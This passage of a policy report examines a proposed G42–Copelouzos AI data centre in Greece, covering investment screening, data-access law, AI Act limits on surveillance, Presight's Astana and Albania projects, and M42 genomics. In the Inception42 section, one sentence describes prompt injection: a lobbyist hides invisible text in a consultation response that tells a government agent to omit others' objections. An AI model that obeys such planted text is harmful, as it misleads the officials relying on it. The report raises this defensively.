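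Critics in the US argue that Washington relaxed its controls significantly without a clear return (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*). Al Kaissi disputes criticism of the July decision and says it will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). If a later administration adopted the critics' view, G42 could lose its privileges in the UAE, and BIS might scrutinize its plants abroad more closely.

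The April deadline matters for Greece mainly because it could change G42's priorities. If the group can't import chips freely into the UAE, a site in Europe becomes more attractive, but if it sells a majority stake to an American company, the new owner might already have plans for Europe. Microsoft, for example, is building its own data centre at Spata and seems to have little reason to pay for a second one with Copelouzos Group.

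### Investment screening in Greece and the EU

Investment screening is a government's review of foreign purchases or projects for risks to security or public order. Greece had no general screening system until parliament passed Law 5202 in May 2025. Under the law, an investor from outside the EU needs approval to acquire 25% or more of a company in a sensitive sector, such as energy, transport, health or digital infrastructure. The threshold is 10% in particularly sensitive sectors, which include AI, cybersecurity, defence and ports. Certain later increases in a stake also need approval. A committee from several ministries examines each case, and the foreign minister then decides whether to approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it.

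The threshold depends on whether an "AI factory" counts as AI or as digital infrastructure. The building, with its transformers and cooling, looks like digital infrastructure, but a company that owned the accelerators and sold AI computing would fit better under AI. If the partners set up one company for everything, it is safer to assume that the 10% threshold applies.

Suppose Copelouzos Group owned 80% of a single company and G42 owned 20%. On that cautious assumption, G42 would need approval even though it couldn't outvote its partner. If the partners instead put the building and the computers in separate companies, Khazna could probably hold 20% of the building company without approval, because its stake would be below the 25% threshold. Reviewers of a minority stake would presumably focus on special rights, such as a budget veto, the power to appoint the technical director or access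 to customer systems.

If G42 held 55%, the share that DAMAC has in its joint project with Public Power Corporation, it would be above both thresholds and the classification would not matter. The minister might then ask for conditions, perhaps Greek or other EU citizens on the board, limits on access from Abu Dhabi, or a guarantee that state customers would keep their service after a sale. Such conditions are common elsewhere, but the Greek government has not announced them for this project.

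Greece can approve an investor with links to a foreign state, but those links affect the assessment. The EU's 2019 screening regulation, which the Greek law implements, allows governments to consider whether a foreign state controls an investor through ownership or significant funding. G42's state shareholder would be relevant, and so might its chairman's post as the UAE's national security adviser. The Greek authorities would at least learn more about G42, whose exact shareholdings are not public, because an investor under review has to explain its ownership and the source of its money.

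The thresholds refer to shares in a company, so they are easier to apply to the purchase of an existing business than to a new building on an empty site. The partners might still have to file when they formed a joint company, and it would be much better to ask the ministry early than to find out after signing. A lease would also complicate screening. If Copelouzos Group owned the building and Core42 rented every hall, the Emirati side might own no shares in a Greek company with a data centre, yet it would run all the computers. Screening based on shares could therefore miss the arrangement that gives G42 the most practical influence over data.

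A refusal seems unlikely in any of these cases, since the government has spent years inviting Emirati investment. PureHealth, which has links to the Abu Dhabi state, completed its purchase of most of a Greek hospital group five months after the law passed, even though health is on the list of sensitive sectors. Energy is also on the list, so the Masdar solar purchase should provide a newer test.

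Greece informs the European Commission and other member states about investments it is reviewing. They can comment, but Greece decides. A revised regulation that EU negotiators agreed on in December 2025 requires every member state to screen investments in certain areas, including AI. It also covers purchases through EU subsidiaries that non-EU investors control, so G42 would not avoid a review by investing through Core42's Dublin office. Member states have 18 months to prepare after the regulation enters into force, so it can't apply before mid-2027. A final contract signed in 2028 would probably fall under it.

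The Commission has stronger powers over foreign subsidies. In 2024 it allowed e&, a telecoms group that the UAE state controls, to buy most of PPF Telecom, but only after e& gave up the benefit of an unlimited state guarantee for that business. A new Greek venture would be far too small for compulsory notification, though the Commission can ask about smaller deals. If Abu Dhabi guaranteed the rent to make the data centre easier to finance, competitors would have an obvious reason to complain to the Commission.

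### Who would control the data

Core42's term "sovereign cloud" is imprecise. A ministry could keep its records in Athens and still depend on an administrator in Abu Dhabi to restart the servers.

| Question | Likely answer for the Greek plant | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the data stored? | In Greece | Backups or support records could go elsewhere |
| Who operates the machines? | Core42 | Staff or sister companies abroad could have access |
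| Who holds the encryption keys? | The customer, if it insists | The data is normally readable while a model works on it |
| Which foreign laws bind the owner? | UAE law, and some US law | A foreign authority could demand data or stop the service |

Storing data in Greece is the easy part, because Core42 can promise that files and backups will stay there and an auditor can check. But this does little to protect the data if someone abroad can open the files.

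Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), regulators consider a Greek bank's customer records to have been transferred to the UAE if a sister company in Abu Dhabi can view them, even if they are still stored in the same place. Transfers are simple when the European Commission has recognised a country's data protection as adequate, but it had not done so for the UAE at the start of 2026. Core42 would therefore normally need standard contractual clauses, and the parties would have to assess whether UAE law lets the recipient comply with them. The simpler solution is to let only staff in the EU see personal data. Core42 could arrange that through its Dublin headquarters or a Greek operator, at some extra staffing cost.

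Encryption protects stored data well. If a bank keeps the key in its own equipment, Core42 can't read the bank's files, and a foreign court could obtain only scrambled data. But the computer has to decrypt a loan application before a model can usefully answer a question about it. Newer accelerators can reduce this exposure considerably through confidential computing, which protects data even in memory and gives the customer digital proof of what software is running. The customer still has to trust the chip's designer and the people who set up the system, and confidential computing can't prevent the operator from switching the service off.

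Engineering can't change the laws that bind Core42's owner. EU law gives Core42 grounds to refuse a foreign demand for data. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order alone doesn't justify handing over personal data, and the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to guard against unlawful foreign government access to other data. Yet a parent company in Abu Dhabi could face an order at home that its Greek subsidiary had a duty to disobey. If the subsidiary complied, a Greek regulator could fine it, but the ministry would already have lost control of the records.

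US law adds to the problem, though G42 doesn't mention this in its marketing. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider within US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever it is stored. Core42 already operates in the United States, so it may have some exposure now. If G42 became an American company to secure chips for the UAE, the exposure would be much clearer, which would weaken what it wants to sell in Europe.

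Its security undertakings could have a similar effect. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the planned tracking system would give US partners real-time visibility over American chips in the UAE and follow every workload on the cluster. Nobody has announced that it will extend to Greece. If it did, a Greek ministry should ask exactly what the US partners would see, because a record of which department ran which task, and when, is more sensitive than a count of chips and customer names.

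Under G42's Digital Embassy model, governments agree in advance whose law governs the data and systems. Core42 operates Greenshield, a product that applies the agreed rules on access, security and audits. A treaty can provide legal protections that a contract with a cloud company can't. Estonia, for instance, keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that protects the premises much like an embassy.

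But G42 designed the idea mainly for a government that wants to use computers in another country. Greek records stored in Greece are already under Greek law. From an agreement, Greece would need a binding promise by the UAE not to order G42 to hand over data or interrupt the service, and perhaps a similar understanding with Washington. Greenshield can record who opened a file, but it can't resolve a conflict between two states. Khaleej Times reports an assurance that the projects will follow EU regulations and standards, but this isn't much of a concession, since they would have to follow EU law anyway.

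The arrangement could be more useful in reverse, with Emirati data stored in Greece. In March 2026, attacks damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE, and EnterpriseAM reports that Amazon later said it couldn't restore access to some data held in only one zone. Emirati ministries and banks now have a strong reason to keep copies of their data far from the Gulf. Core42 already knows these potential customers and could sell them storage in a Greek data centre with embassy-like protection.

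European policy is moving towards stricter tests for sensitive public data. In October 2025 the Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchases, which grades suppliers on criteria such as foreign legal exposure, control of operations and dependence on non-EU technology. Core42 would probably score well on data location and poorly on ownership and supply. The Commission has also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to set common expectations for public bodies that buy cloud services. The act is not yet law, and its final form could determine whether an Emirati-owned provider can compete for the most sensitive Greek contracts.

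Microsoft, Google and Amazon should be held to the same standard as G42, because they are subject to American law. A manager at Microsoft France told the French Senate in 2025 that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities. A Greek customer that moved from an American cloud to Core42 would still be subject to foreign law, now including the UAE's, and its new provider would be much closer to its home government. For a ministry, the stronger arrangement would be for an EU company to run the machines, with the ministry holding the encryption keys and nobody abroad having routine access. Orange and Capgemini already offer something like this in France, where their joint company Bleu runs Microsoft's cloud software. Copelouzos Group has no known experience of running a cloud, so it would need to hire or bring in another partner to do this in Greece.

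## AI services for ministries, cities and medical research

Presight, Inception42 and M42 could begin most of their work in Greece without the Copelouzos–G42 data centre, because their software needs fairly little computing power. A ministry can also try the software in one city and stop if the results are poor. The bigger obstacles are EU rules on surveillance and health data, and a shortage of measured results from earlier projects.

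The companies have published only general aims, so much of this table rests on how such systems usually work.

| Service | Data going in | What comes out | Who would act on it | First demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presight: waste | Bin levels, truck positions, street maps | Collection routes | Municipal crews | Synthetic and open data |
| Presight: water | Flow and pressure readings | Leak warnings | Water company engineers | Synthetic and open data |
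| Presight: public safety | Camera footage, transport data | Alerts | Police, transport operators | None named |
| Inception42: government | Draft laws, progress reports | Briefings, warnings about delays | Ministers and officials | None named |
| Inception42: education | Lessons, pupils' answers | Explanations and exercises | Pupils and teachers | None named |
| M42: genomics | DNA samples, medical records | Links between genes and disease | Researchers and doctors | None named |

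### Waste collection and water leaks

Many cities send rubbish trucks along fixed routes whether the bins are full or not. If sensors showed that 80 of the 200 bins on a route were nearly empty, Presight's software could plan a shorter route and change it when a truck broke down. This would cut the distance by less than 40%, because the truck would still drive past many of the bins it skipped. A box pressed against a sensor can make an empty bin look full, and a full bin wrongly left off the route will smell after two days in August. The city would need to compare the distance driven and the number of complaints with those in a similar district that kept its old routes.

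Leaks are a better test of the software because they are hidden. Water companies often divide their network into districts and measure the flow into each one. In a hypothetical district of 2,000 homes, the inflow falls to about 6 cubic metres an hour between 2 and 4 in the morning, when few people use water, and the standard deviation from night to night is 0.8. If the meter reads 10 one night, the increase is five standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. Over a full day, the extra flow would come to 96 cubic metres, enough for 640 people at 150 litres each.

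An AI agent could then check for other causes, such as a hotel filling its pool, or an open valve to a neighbouring district, where the inflow would have fallen by the same amount. If a leak was still the best explanation, the agent would draft a repair order, and an engineer would decide whether to send a crew. The crew would need listening equipment to find the exact place, since the flow reading covers the whole district.

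Small leaks are much harder to find. A leak of 1 cubic metre an hour barely exceeds the normal variation on a single night. Averaging 16 nights cuts that variation to 0.2 cubic metres an hour, making the leak obvious, but by then the company has lost 384 cubic metres. A more sensitive alarm would create a problem with false alarms. With 500 districts and an alarm set at three standard deviations, chance alone would produce about 250 a year, and holidays and heatwaves would add more. Engineers who dug too often without finding a leak would soon ignore the warnings.

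A spreadsheet can do this arithmetic and flag possible problems without agentic AI, so Presight has to show that its agents are good at the checking that follows.

A demonstration on synthetic data can't show that very well, because whoever creates the readings also decides what a leak looks like, probably a clean jump in flow. In a real network, meters drift, maps contain errors, and workers sometimes replace sensors without telling the control room.

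Open data would help only a little. In.gr's *The Superfund in the realm of open data* (2022) reports that a Greek state holding fund published the number of water connections in 92 areas of Attica that year. These counts help estimate how much water an area should use at night, but leak detection also requires frequent flow readings. Proto Thema's *Το data.gov.gr είναι η νέα εθνική πύλη για τα ανοιχτά δεδομένα* reports that the national portal had 9,523 datasets at its relaunch in May 2026. It had 23,000 by the end of November, according to newsit.gr. Papastergiou, the digital governance minister, said at the relaunch that it was hard to persuade the Greek state to open its data and that quality mattered as much as volume.

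A second trial could use last year's real readings from one water company, with the repair records hidden from Presight. The company would learn how many leaks the software found, how early, and how often it was wrong. Presight has some relevant experience, since it helped develop a command centre for Abu Dhabi's electricity and water sectors, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Department of Energy partners with Presight and AIQ to enhance AI solutions*. But Greece has more than a hundred municipal water companies, and many would first need meters.

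Myportal.gr reports that Papastergiou expects projects worth €50–60 million to digitise water networks and build "digital twins", computer models that track the state of the real pipes. Presight presumably hopes to win some of that work, and the demonstration would give it an early look at what the ministry wants.

### Public safety and the AI Act

The wider aim of Presight's agreement is "real-time intelligence" for public safety. Gulf News' *Khazna and Core42 to explore data centre and cloud infrastructure* adds that the partners will look at safety on public transport. "Real-time intelligence" could mean anything from counting passengers on a platform to recognising their faces, and the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, puts very different limits on these uses.

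The EU AI Act normally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply: the system identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database, it does so in real time, it does so in a publicly accessible place, and it is used for law enforcement. The German regulator gives the example of police installing mobile cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people (Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*).

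The act allows three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism. They may also look for a suspect in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the country must have passed a law that permits the exception, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, and two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

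The last requirement is sensible because wanted people are rare. If 100,000 passengers used a station every day and the software wrongly matched one in 10,000, it would flag 70 innocent people a week. If one wanted person passed through that week, nearly every alert would be false, even though the software classified 99.99% of passengers correctly.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* explains that the ban doesn't apply to searching recorded footage if the person has probably left the place before the software runs, but the system is still high-risk. Selling live recognition software is also legal, since police can use it under the exceptions. Presight could therefore lawfully install cameras and software that police could then use illegally, so Greek officials would have to control how police use the system after delivery.

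| Possible use in Greece | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police scan faces live in a square | Ban, with three exceptions |
| Police search old footage for a suspect's face | High-risk |
| Software predicts that a person will commit a crime from a personality profile alone | Ban |
| Software controls water valves or traffic lights as a safety component | High-risk |
| Software counts passengers without identifying them | Usually no special duties |
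| Software suggests where a pipe is leaking | Probably no special duties |

Whether the water entries count as high-risk depends on what the software can do by itself. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on Artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes safety components in the water supply. A warning that an engineer can ignore is probably not a safety component, but software that closes valves may well be one.

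Capital.gr reported that Papastergiou expected parliament to vote on Greece's AI Act law in June 2026. It is unclear whether Greek police can use any of the exceptions.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must test them thoroughly, show that they comply with the rules and design them for human supervision (EU-OSHA, 2024). Most of these duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as education, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The bans and data-protection law already apply.

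Systems that reach the market before the new dates also get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the original act, such systems are generally exempt from the high-risk duties until their makers change the design significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If Presight installed a high-risk system in Greece in early 2027, the ministry might run it for some time without the full protections. The ministry could avoid this by writing the same duties into the contract.

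### Presight's record in Astana and Albania

Presight's largest comparable project is in Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan. The company signed a six-year, $190 million agreement with the city in February 2025 (Presight, 2025). By 2026 the project's platform combined video from more than 60,000 cameras with data from over 15 city and national systems, according to Smolin's *Astana Enters Top 100 Safest Cities as Smart City Project Expands*. The city planned to equip new cameras with more than 35 kinds of video analysis, including face and behaviour recognition (El.kz, *How Smart City project implemented in Astana*, 2025).

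Presight has clearly built a large system, but the evidence that it works is much weaker. Astana's mayor says cameras help solve half of crimes, but that doesn't show how many of those crimes the police would have solved anyway, or what Presight's software adds to an ordinary recording. The city also rose from 105th to 81st in a safety ranking by Numbeo, which surveys visitors to its website, but many things could explain that rise. Comparing crime and emergency response times in Astana and another Kazakh city, before and after the installation, would be far more useful. In its April 2026 account, Presight promises faster responses and better coordination but gives no measurements.

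In Astana, 91% of residents surveyed supported centralised AI video surveillance, according to The Astana Times' *Astana Advances Smart City Project to Strengthen Public Safety*. But the city ran the survey through its own Smart City app, whose users may be keener on such technology than other residents.

Albania is a closer comparison for Greece. In December 2025 Presight agreed to install a system across 20 cities and 28 border points there (Presight, 2025). A loan from the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development is financing the system, which includes 2,239 number-plate cameras and 3,816 police body cameras, according to Middle East AI News' *Presight wins multi-year Albania Smart Nation AI contract*. The first estimate was $60 million. The price later reached $118.5 million, or about $140 million with VAT, according to Alfapress's *“Smart City”/ $140 million in debt*.

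| Part of the Albanian contract | $ million |
|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | 62.4 |
| Software licences | 31.0 |
| Four years of maintenance | 17.1 |
| Professional services | 8.0 |
| Total before VAT | 118.5 |

Only about a quarter of the money is for software. Alfapress' *The game continues* reports that Albania will repay the loan over 15 years at 4% interest and that it awarded the contract without a tender. With equal annual payments, Albania would pay about $10.7 million a year, or $160 million in total. The arrangement benefits Abu Dhabi, which earns interest on money that goes straight to an Abu Dhabi company. It also helps explain how Presight went from a letter of intent to a contract in about ten months.

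The most useful evidence comes from Albania's schools, where the project began with 20 schools, each with about 30 cameras meant to detect fights, weapons, smoking and intruders. Albeu's *BIRN: Shortcomings in the implementation of the “Smart City” project* describes a draft inspection report by the country's data-protection commissioner, obtained by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN). The commissioner found no evidence that anyone had assessed the risks to pupils' privacy beforehand. Users still had default passwords, and some schools kept footage for more than 30 days. Staff said their training had not been clear or practical enough. The report is a draft, and some of the failings belong to the schools and the Albanian state, but Presight was carrying out the project, and weak passwords and poor training are basic mistakes.

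Albanian officials have also left it unclear who can see the footage from school cameras. The interior minister said that police would receive encrypted alerts instead of footage, according to BIRN's *“Smart City” premton siguri në shkolla*, but IntelliNews' *Albania expands smart cameras to boost security in schools* (2026) reports that the footage is connected to the national monitoring centre and the police. Prime Minister Edi Rama nevertheless announced in September 2026 that he would extend the system to more schools.

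The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that the authorities expect the Smart City measures to reduce road casualties by 45%, but measured benefits are missing here too.

Several of the same failings would also violate Greek law, because the GDPR requires an assessment before high-risk surveillance begins. But in 2024 Greece's data-protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 over two surveillance systems in refugee camps, partly because the ministry's assessments were inadequate.

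Presight's agreement with Greece so far looks more like its agreement with Montenegro's interior ministry, which starts with a feasibility study and a review of existing data (Zawya's *Presight and Montenegro sign MOU to advance AI-enabled national infrastructure*). Starting with water and rubbish is the safer choice for Greece. If the city cameras come later, the ministry should treat them as a separate purchase, because a company's success at detecting leaks is very little evidence of how it handles footage of children.

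### Inception42's tools for government

Inception42 wants to support cabinet meetings and track progress on government priorities. Before a meeting, its software might summarise draft laws and flag when two ministries were counting on the same money. Afterwards it could turn decisions into tasks, check each ministry's progress weekly and report delays to the prime minister's office. Advisers already do this work, so the software would mainly save them reading time.

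An agent could also repeat officials' mistakes. Suppose a ministry reports that a hospital is 80% complete because it has spent 80% of the budget, when the builders have finished only half the work. An agent that reads only the report will give the cabinet the wrong figure. A link from each statement to the original document would help an adviser check it, but somebody would still have to call the hospital to find out how much has been built.

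Errors also build up when agents do long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Officials should therefore approve the steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending instructions to another ministry. Agents can also follow instructions hidden in the documents they read. A lobbyist could put invisible text in a consultation response that tells the agent to leave out other people's objections.

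Confidentiality is a bigger worry here than with leak detection. Cabinet papers can contain defence plans or tax changes that would move markets. A tool that can read every ministry's files is an attractive target for spies, and it could also reveal one minister's drafts to another. The simplest protection is to give the tool only the access its user already has. The government would also want to run it on computers under Greek control, for the reasons given in the previous section.

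The training of officials would add to an existing programme. Demosthenis Anagnostopoulos, the ministry's secretary general for information systems, said in November that Greece had provided 60,000 licences for office software with AI and trained about 30,000 of the users (gazzetta.gr, *Δημοσθένης Αναγνωστόπουλος στον Economist*). Supervising an agent takes somewhat different skills from using a chatbot, whose answers an official can read before using them. The official has to decide in advance what the agent may do alone, and notice when it has gone wrong.

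Anagnostopoulos wants projects to produce measurable improvements. For Inception42, the ministry could measure how long offices take to process an application and how many decisions citizens successfully appeal. Ordinary software may improve both as much. Newsit.gr reports that from early 2027, Greek agencies should be able to fetch documents from one another automatically with a citizen's consent. This would remove much paperwork without AI agents.

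EU rules normally require a ministry to hold a tender when it buys services worth more than about €140,000, with a few exceptions, including for some projects under treaties with non-EU countries. A pilot can still give its supplier an advantage in the tender. After a year, the supplier knows the ministry's systems and the staff are used to its product, so a rival has to persuade the ministry to start again with a different one.

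Anagnostopoulos has described this risk himself, asking what would happen to a small European company that built its work around one commercial AI model if the provider raised prices or changed the terms. A ministry has more bargaining power, but it can't easily close for a month while it changes supplier. It should insist on being able to export its data and instructions in a standard format, and on testing a different model with the same tools before it signs. If Greece also bought Presight's platform and ran both on Core42's computers, one dispute with G42 could affect police alerts and cabinet papers at the same time.

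None of the reports on the Athens agreements cites results from Inception42's earlier government work. Agentic AI is also fairly new for its sister company Presight, whose programme for small businesses in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2026, was starting with a pilot group out of a possible 102,000 firms. The Greek ministry would be an early customer, so it might get a good price and close attention from the company's engineers, but it might also encounter more faults.

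### AI tutors

An AI tutor uses the curriculum and a pupil's answers to explain topics or set exercises. It may confidently give a wrong explanation, or do so much of the homework that the pupil learns little. A fair trial would give the tutor to some classes but not to similar ones, then test all the pupils without it.

Its legal status depends on what it does with the answers. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that only specified uses in education are high-risk. According to SpringLex's 2024 text of the EU AI Act, these include deciding who gets into a school or which school they go to, evaluating learning outcomes (including when the results steer what a pupil learns next), and watching for cheating in exams.

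A tutor that only explained quadratic equations on request would probably avoid the high-risk duties, though it would have to make clear that it was a machine. If it also marked students' answers and used them to choose the next lesson, it would probably be high-risk. Most of the benefit of a personal tutor comes from adapting lessons to the student, so Inception42 should expect the high-risk duties to apply from December 2027.

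The law already bars software from inferring pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, as *Prohibited AI Practices* sets out. Inception42 could let a pupil click a button marked "I'm lost", but it couldn't use the camera to infer that she was bored.

Greece has other suppliers to choose from. Under a 2025 agreement with OpenAI, it planned to try a version of ChatGPT in secondary schools. Inception42 would have to show that its tutor was better, cheaper or stronger in Greek.

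### M42 and Athens LifeTech Park

The National reports that M42 and the park want to find biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of how a patient will respond to treatment. Their priorities are cancer, rare genetic diseases and neuroscience.

To sequence a genome, a laboratory extracts DNA from blood or saliva, and a machine reads it in short fragments. Software then matches the fragments to a reference genome of about 3 billion letters. A typical person differs from that reference in 4 to 5 million places, and nearly all the differences are harmless.

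Population genomics helps doctors find the few genetic variants that matter to a patient's illness. Suppose a child has a rare, unexplained heart disease and an unusual variant in a heart gene. If 2% of healthy Greeks carry the same variant, it is unlikely to be the cause. But if the available databases contain few Greeks, the doctor can't tell how common the variant is among them.

The number of volunteers needed depends on how rare the variants are. A study of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing a variant that one person in 1,000 carries. With 5,000 people, the chance falls below 1%.

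M42 has done this on a much larger scale. G42 Healthcare and Mubadala Health merged in 2023 to form M42, which has more than 480 facilities in 26 countries, according to Zawya's *M42 and Arcera partner to advance biopharma localization*. M42 does the sequencing for the Emirati genome programme, which aims to cover a million citizens. G42's chief executive gave a figure of more than 800,000 samples, about four-fifths of the target if each sample came from a different person. At roughly 100 gigabytes of raw data per genome, 800,000 samples would amount to about 80 petabytes.

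This is strong evidence that M42 can run a big sequencing laboratory, but weaker evidence that patients get better treatment, which depends on how often a result changes what a doctor does. The Emirati database would be only a partial guide for Greek patients, because variants common in one population can be rare in another. Greece would benefit mainly from M42's methods and machines, and would still need Greek volunteers.

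M42 and Abu Dhabi's health regulator also run a biobank that links its samples to genomic and clinical information (Zawya's *Abu Dhabi Biobank and BioTwin announce strategic partnership*, 2026). The biobank's first project with the company BioTwin is about screening for several cancers.

M42's wastewater monitoring would be simpler to copy because it doesn't need medical records, but it is not among the announced subjects of the Greek agreement. Since 2022 M42's laboratory has analysed more than 75,000 samples for over 400 chemical and biological indicators, according to Gulf News' *AI is scanning Abu Dhabi's wastewater for health risks before they surface* (2026). Thessaloniki's water company and university did similar work on a smaller scale during the coronavirus pandemic, in.gr reports.

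Athens LifeTech Park's laboratories at Spata specialise in measuring drugs in the body and in early clinical development. Two weeks before the M42 agreement, the park signed a memorandum with Papageorgiou hospital in Thessaloniki, which has a clinical research unit, newsbomb.gr reports. Their cooperation includes bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic medicine reaches the bloodstream like the original. These skills are useful for drug trials, but a national genome study also needs hospitals that can recruit thousands of volunteers, and M42 would need more Greek partners for that.

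The start-up exchange is the easiest part to begin. Emirati life-science companies would get a base in the park's incubator, and Greek and other European companies would get access to the UAE through M42's network. In the UAE, the exchange could use Biosphere Labs, a shared laboratory in Masdar City that M42 helped to develop (Zawya's *Masdar City opens Biosphere Labs*, 2026). A desk and laboratory bench would save a young company money, but the company would still need separate approval for its medicine or device in each market. The partners could reasonably judge the exchange by how many companies start a trial or find a customer abroad, which is a better measure than how many move in.

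### Consent and the European Health Data Space

Genetic data gets extra protection under the GDPR because it reveals a person's health risks and ancestry, as well as information about their relatives. Removing the name doesn't make a genome anonymous, since someone with another sample from the same person can match the two. Researchers therefore need a specific legal ground to use it, such as the person's explicit consent or a research law with safeguards. Greek law also forbids using genetic data for health and life insurance.

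A proper consent form for the M42 project would cover who can use the data, whether companies can profit from it, whether foreign researchers can have access, and what happens if a volunteer withdraws. The laboratory can destroy a volunteer's sample and delete their file, but it can't remove them from results already published. Existing Greek biobanks may have a harder problem, because patients who gave blood for a hospital study ten years ago may never have agreed to share their samples or data with an Emirati company.

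The European Health Data Space, an EU law that came into force in March 2025, will eventually offer another route. Researchers will be able to apply to a national body for a permit to use health records. They will work inside a secure computer system and take out only anonymous results. People can generally opt out, and member states can set stricter rules for genetic data. Most of the research rules apply from March 2029, and those for genomic data apply from March 2031. Countries outside the EU can ask to join the cross-border network only from 2034. If M42 and the park want to start soon, they will have to rely mainly on consent and existing Greek law.

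That law may change. Papastergiou said in November 2026 that a health ministry bill on opening and connecting data would reach parliament in December, according to myportal.gr. He has also named anonymised health data as a priority, but a full genome is hard to anonymise.

The partners could use federated analysis to link their biobanks without sending genomes abroad. Each side would run the same program on its own data and share only the totals.

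| | Patients with the variant | Healthy people with the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Athens | 30 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Abu Dhabi | 45 of 1,500 | 30 of 1,500 |
| Together | 75 of 2,500 | 50 of 2,500 |

In both places 3% of patients and 2% of healthy people carry the variant. The difference is 1.4 standard errors in Athens and 1.8 in Abu Dhabi, so neither result meets the usual threshold of about 2. Together they reach 2.3. The researchers have learned something that neither biobank could show alone, and only eight numbers have crossed the border. (A search through millions of variants would need much stronger evidence, because chance produces many differences of this size.)

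Federated analysis is difficult because both sides have to define the disease in the same way and process the samples similarly. Very small totals can also expose people, for example if only two patients in a region have the disease. A Greek reviewer should check each result before release and withhold those for small groups. This arrangement would still satisfy most of the agreement's scientific aims, and it would be quicker than moving the data. Sending 100,000 genomes at 10 gigabits a second would take about three months.

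### How much of this needs the data centre

Even at national scale, the services would fill only a small part of a large data centre. The estimates below are deliberately high and use the earlier figure of 2 kW per accelerator.

| Service | Assumed use | Accelerators | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak warnings and waste routes | Readings from the whole country | Very few | Less than 0.1 MW |
| City cameras | 60,000 cameras, 30 per accelerator | 2,000 | 4 MW |
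| Agents for officials | 60,000 users, 5% active at once, 5 per accelerator | 600 | 1.2 MW |
| AI tutors | 1.3 million pupils, 2% active at once, 50 per accelerator | About 500 | 1 MW |
| Genome processing | 100,000 a year, 4 accelerator-hours each | About 50 | 0.1 MW |

The services would use a little over 6 MW in total, compared with 100 MW for the hypothetical plant. Nearly two-thirds of that total is for a camera network as big as Astana's, which Greece has not proposed. Without the cameras, the services would use less than half the capacity of one of QAJ1's 5 MW halls. These estimates are rough, but even three times the total would be far below 100 MW.

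Greece has other places to run these services. Papastergiou plans a €43 million public computing system at Kozani to run AI models in fields including health and energy, myportal.gr reports. The leak detector could run on an ordinary server at the water company. For Astana, Presight built a separate data centre for the city's systems, so its platform doesn't depend on a large commercial one.

Core42 presumably wants the Greek state as a customer, partly because that might reassure other customers. But if the large data centre can't open before 2030, the ministry will have to run any successful pilot elsewhere for several years, and would then need a good reason to move it to the new site.

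## What became of earlier UAE and G42 data-centre deals

Since 2024, G42 and other Emirati investors have announced six data-centre deals abroad that are useful comparisons for the plan with Copelouzos Group. Only one, a computing cluster in Grenoble, has clearly had servers installed, and it ran late. The closest precedent is a 2024 memorandum on up to 500 MW of data centres in Greece, but no data centre is known to have been built as a result.

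### From a memorandum to a working plant

A project like this normally goes through six stages, and each leaves some public evidence.

| Stage | What the partners do | Evidence an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Compare sites, power supplies and likely demand | A named site; a request for a grid connection or environmental permit |
| Definitive agreement | Fix scope, ownership, price and timetable | A joint company in the commercial register; a signed lease |
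| Financing and final investment decision | Commit the money | Named lenders and amounts; large equipment orders |
| Construction | Put up the building and install power and cooling | A building permit; a named contractor; photographs of the site |
| Chip delivery | Install and test the accelerators | A measured result in a public ranking |
| First customers | Sell computing | A customer who confirms using the plant; prices for that location |

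The stages overlap. A developer may order transformers before the final investment decision because manufacturers take so long to deliver them. Lenders often want a customer's contract before they lend, so the first customer may sign years before it can use any computing capacity.

The quality of the evidence matters as much as the project's stage. Press releases are weak evidence because they are easy to issue, and companies tend to describe planned facilities as if they already existed. Statements to a stock exchange and testimony under oath are stronger because the speaker can get into legal trouble for making false ones. The Copelouzos–G42 plan is at the earliest stage in the table, since the partners haven't named a site.

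| Deal | Date and document | Promise | Furthest stage with public evidence, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | February 2024, memorandum between ministries | Up to 500 MW, no date | Memorandum |
| Campus in France | February 2025, agreement between governments | Up to 1,000 MW, no date at first | Joint venture announced |
| Grenoble | February 2025, company announcement | Full operation by mid-2025 | Servers installed, some probably in use |
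| Colosseum, Italy | May 2025, memorandum | $1 billion over five years | Deployment under way, on Core42's word |
| Lombardy, Italy | July 2025, preliminary agreement | Up to 500 MW in stages, no date | Preliminary agreement |
| Vietnam | February 2026, framework agreement | Three sites, no date | Framework agreement |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | May 2025, partnership | 200 MW in 2026 | Construction well advanced, some chips in the country |

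### The 2024 memorandum with Greece

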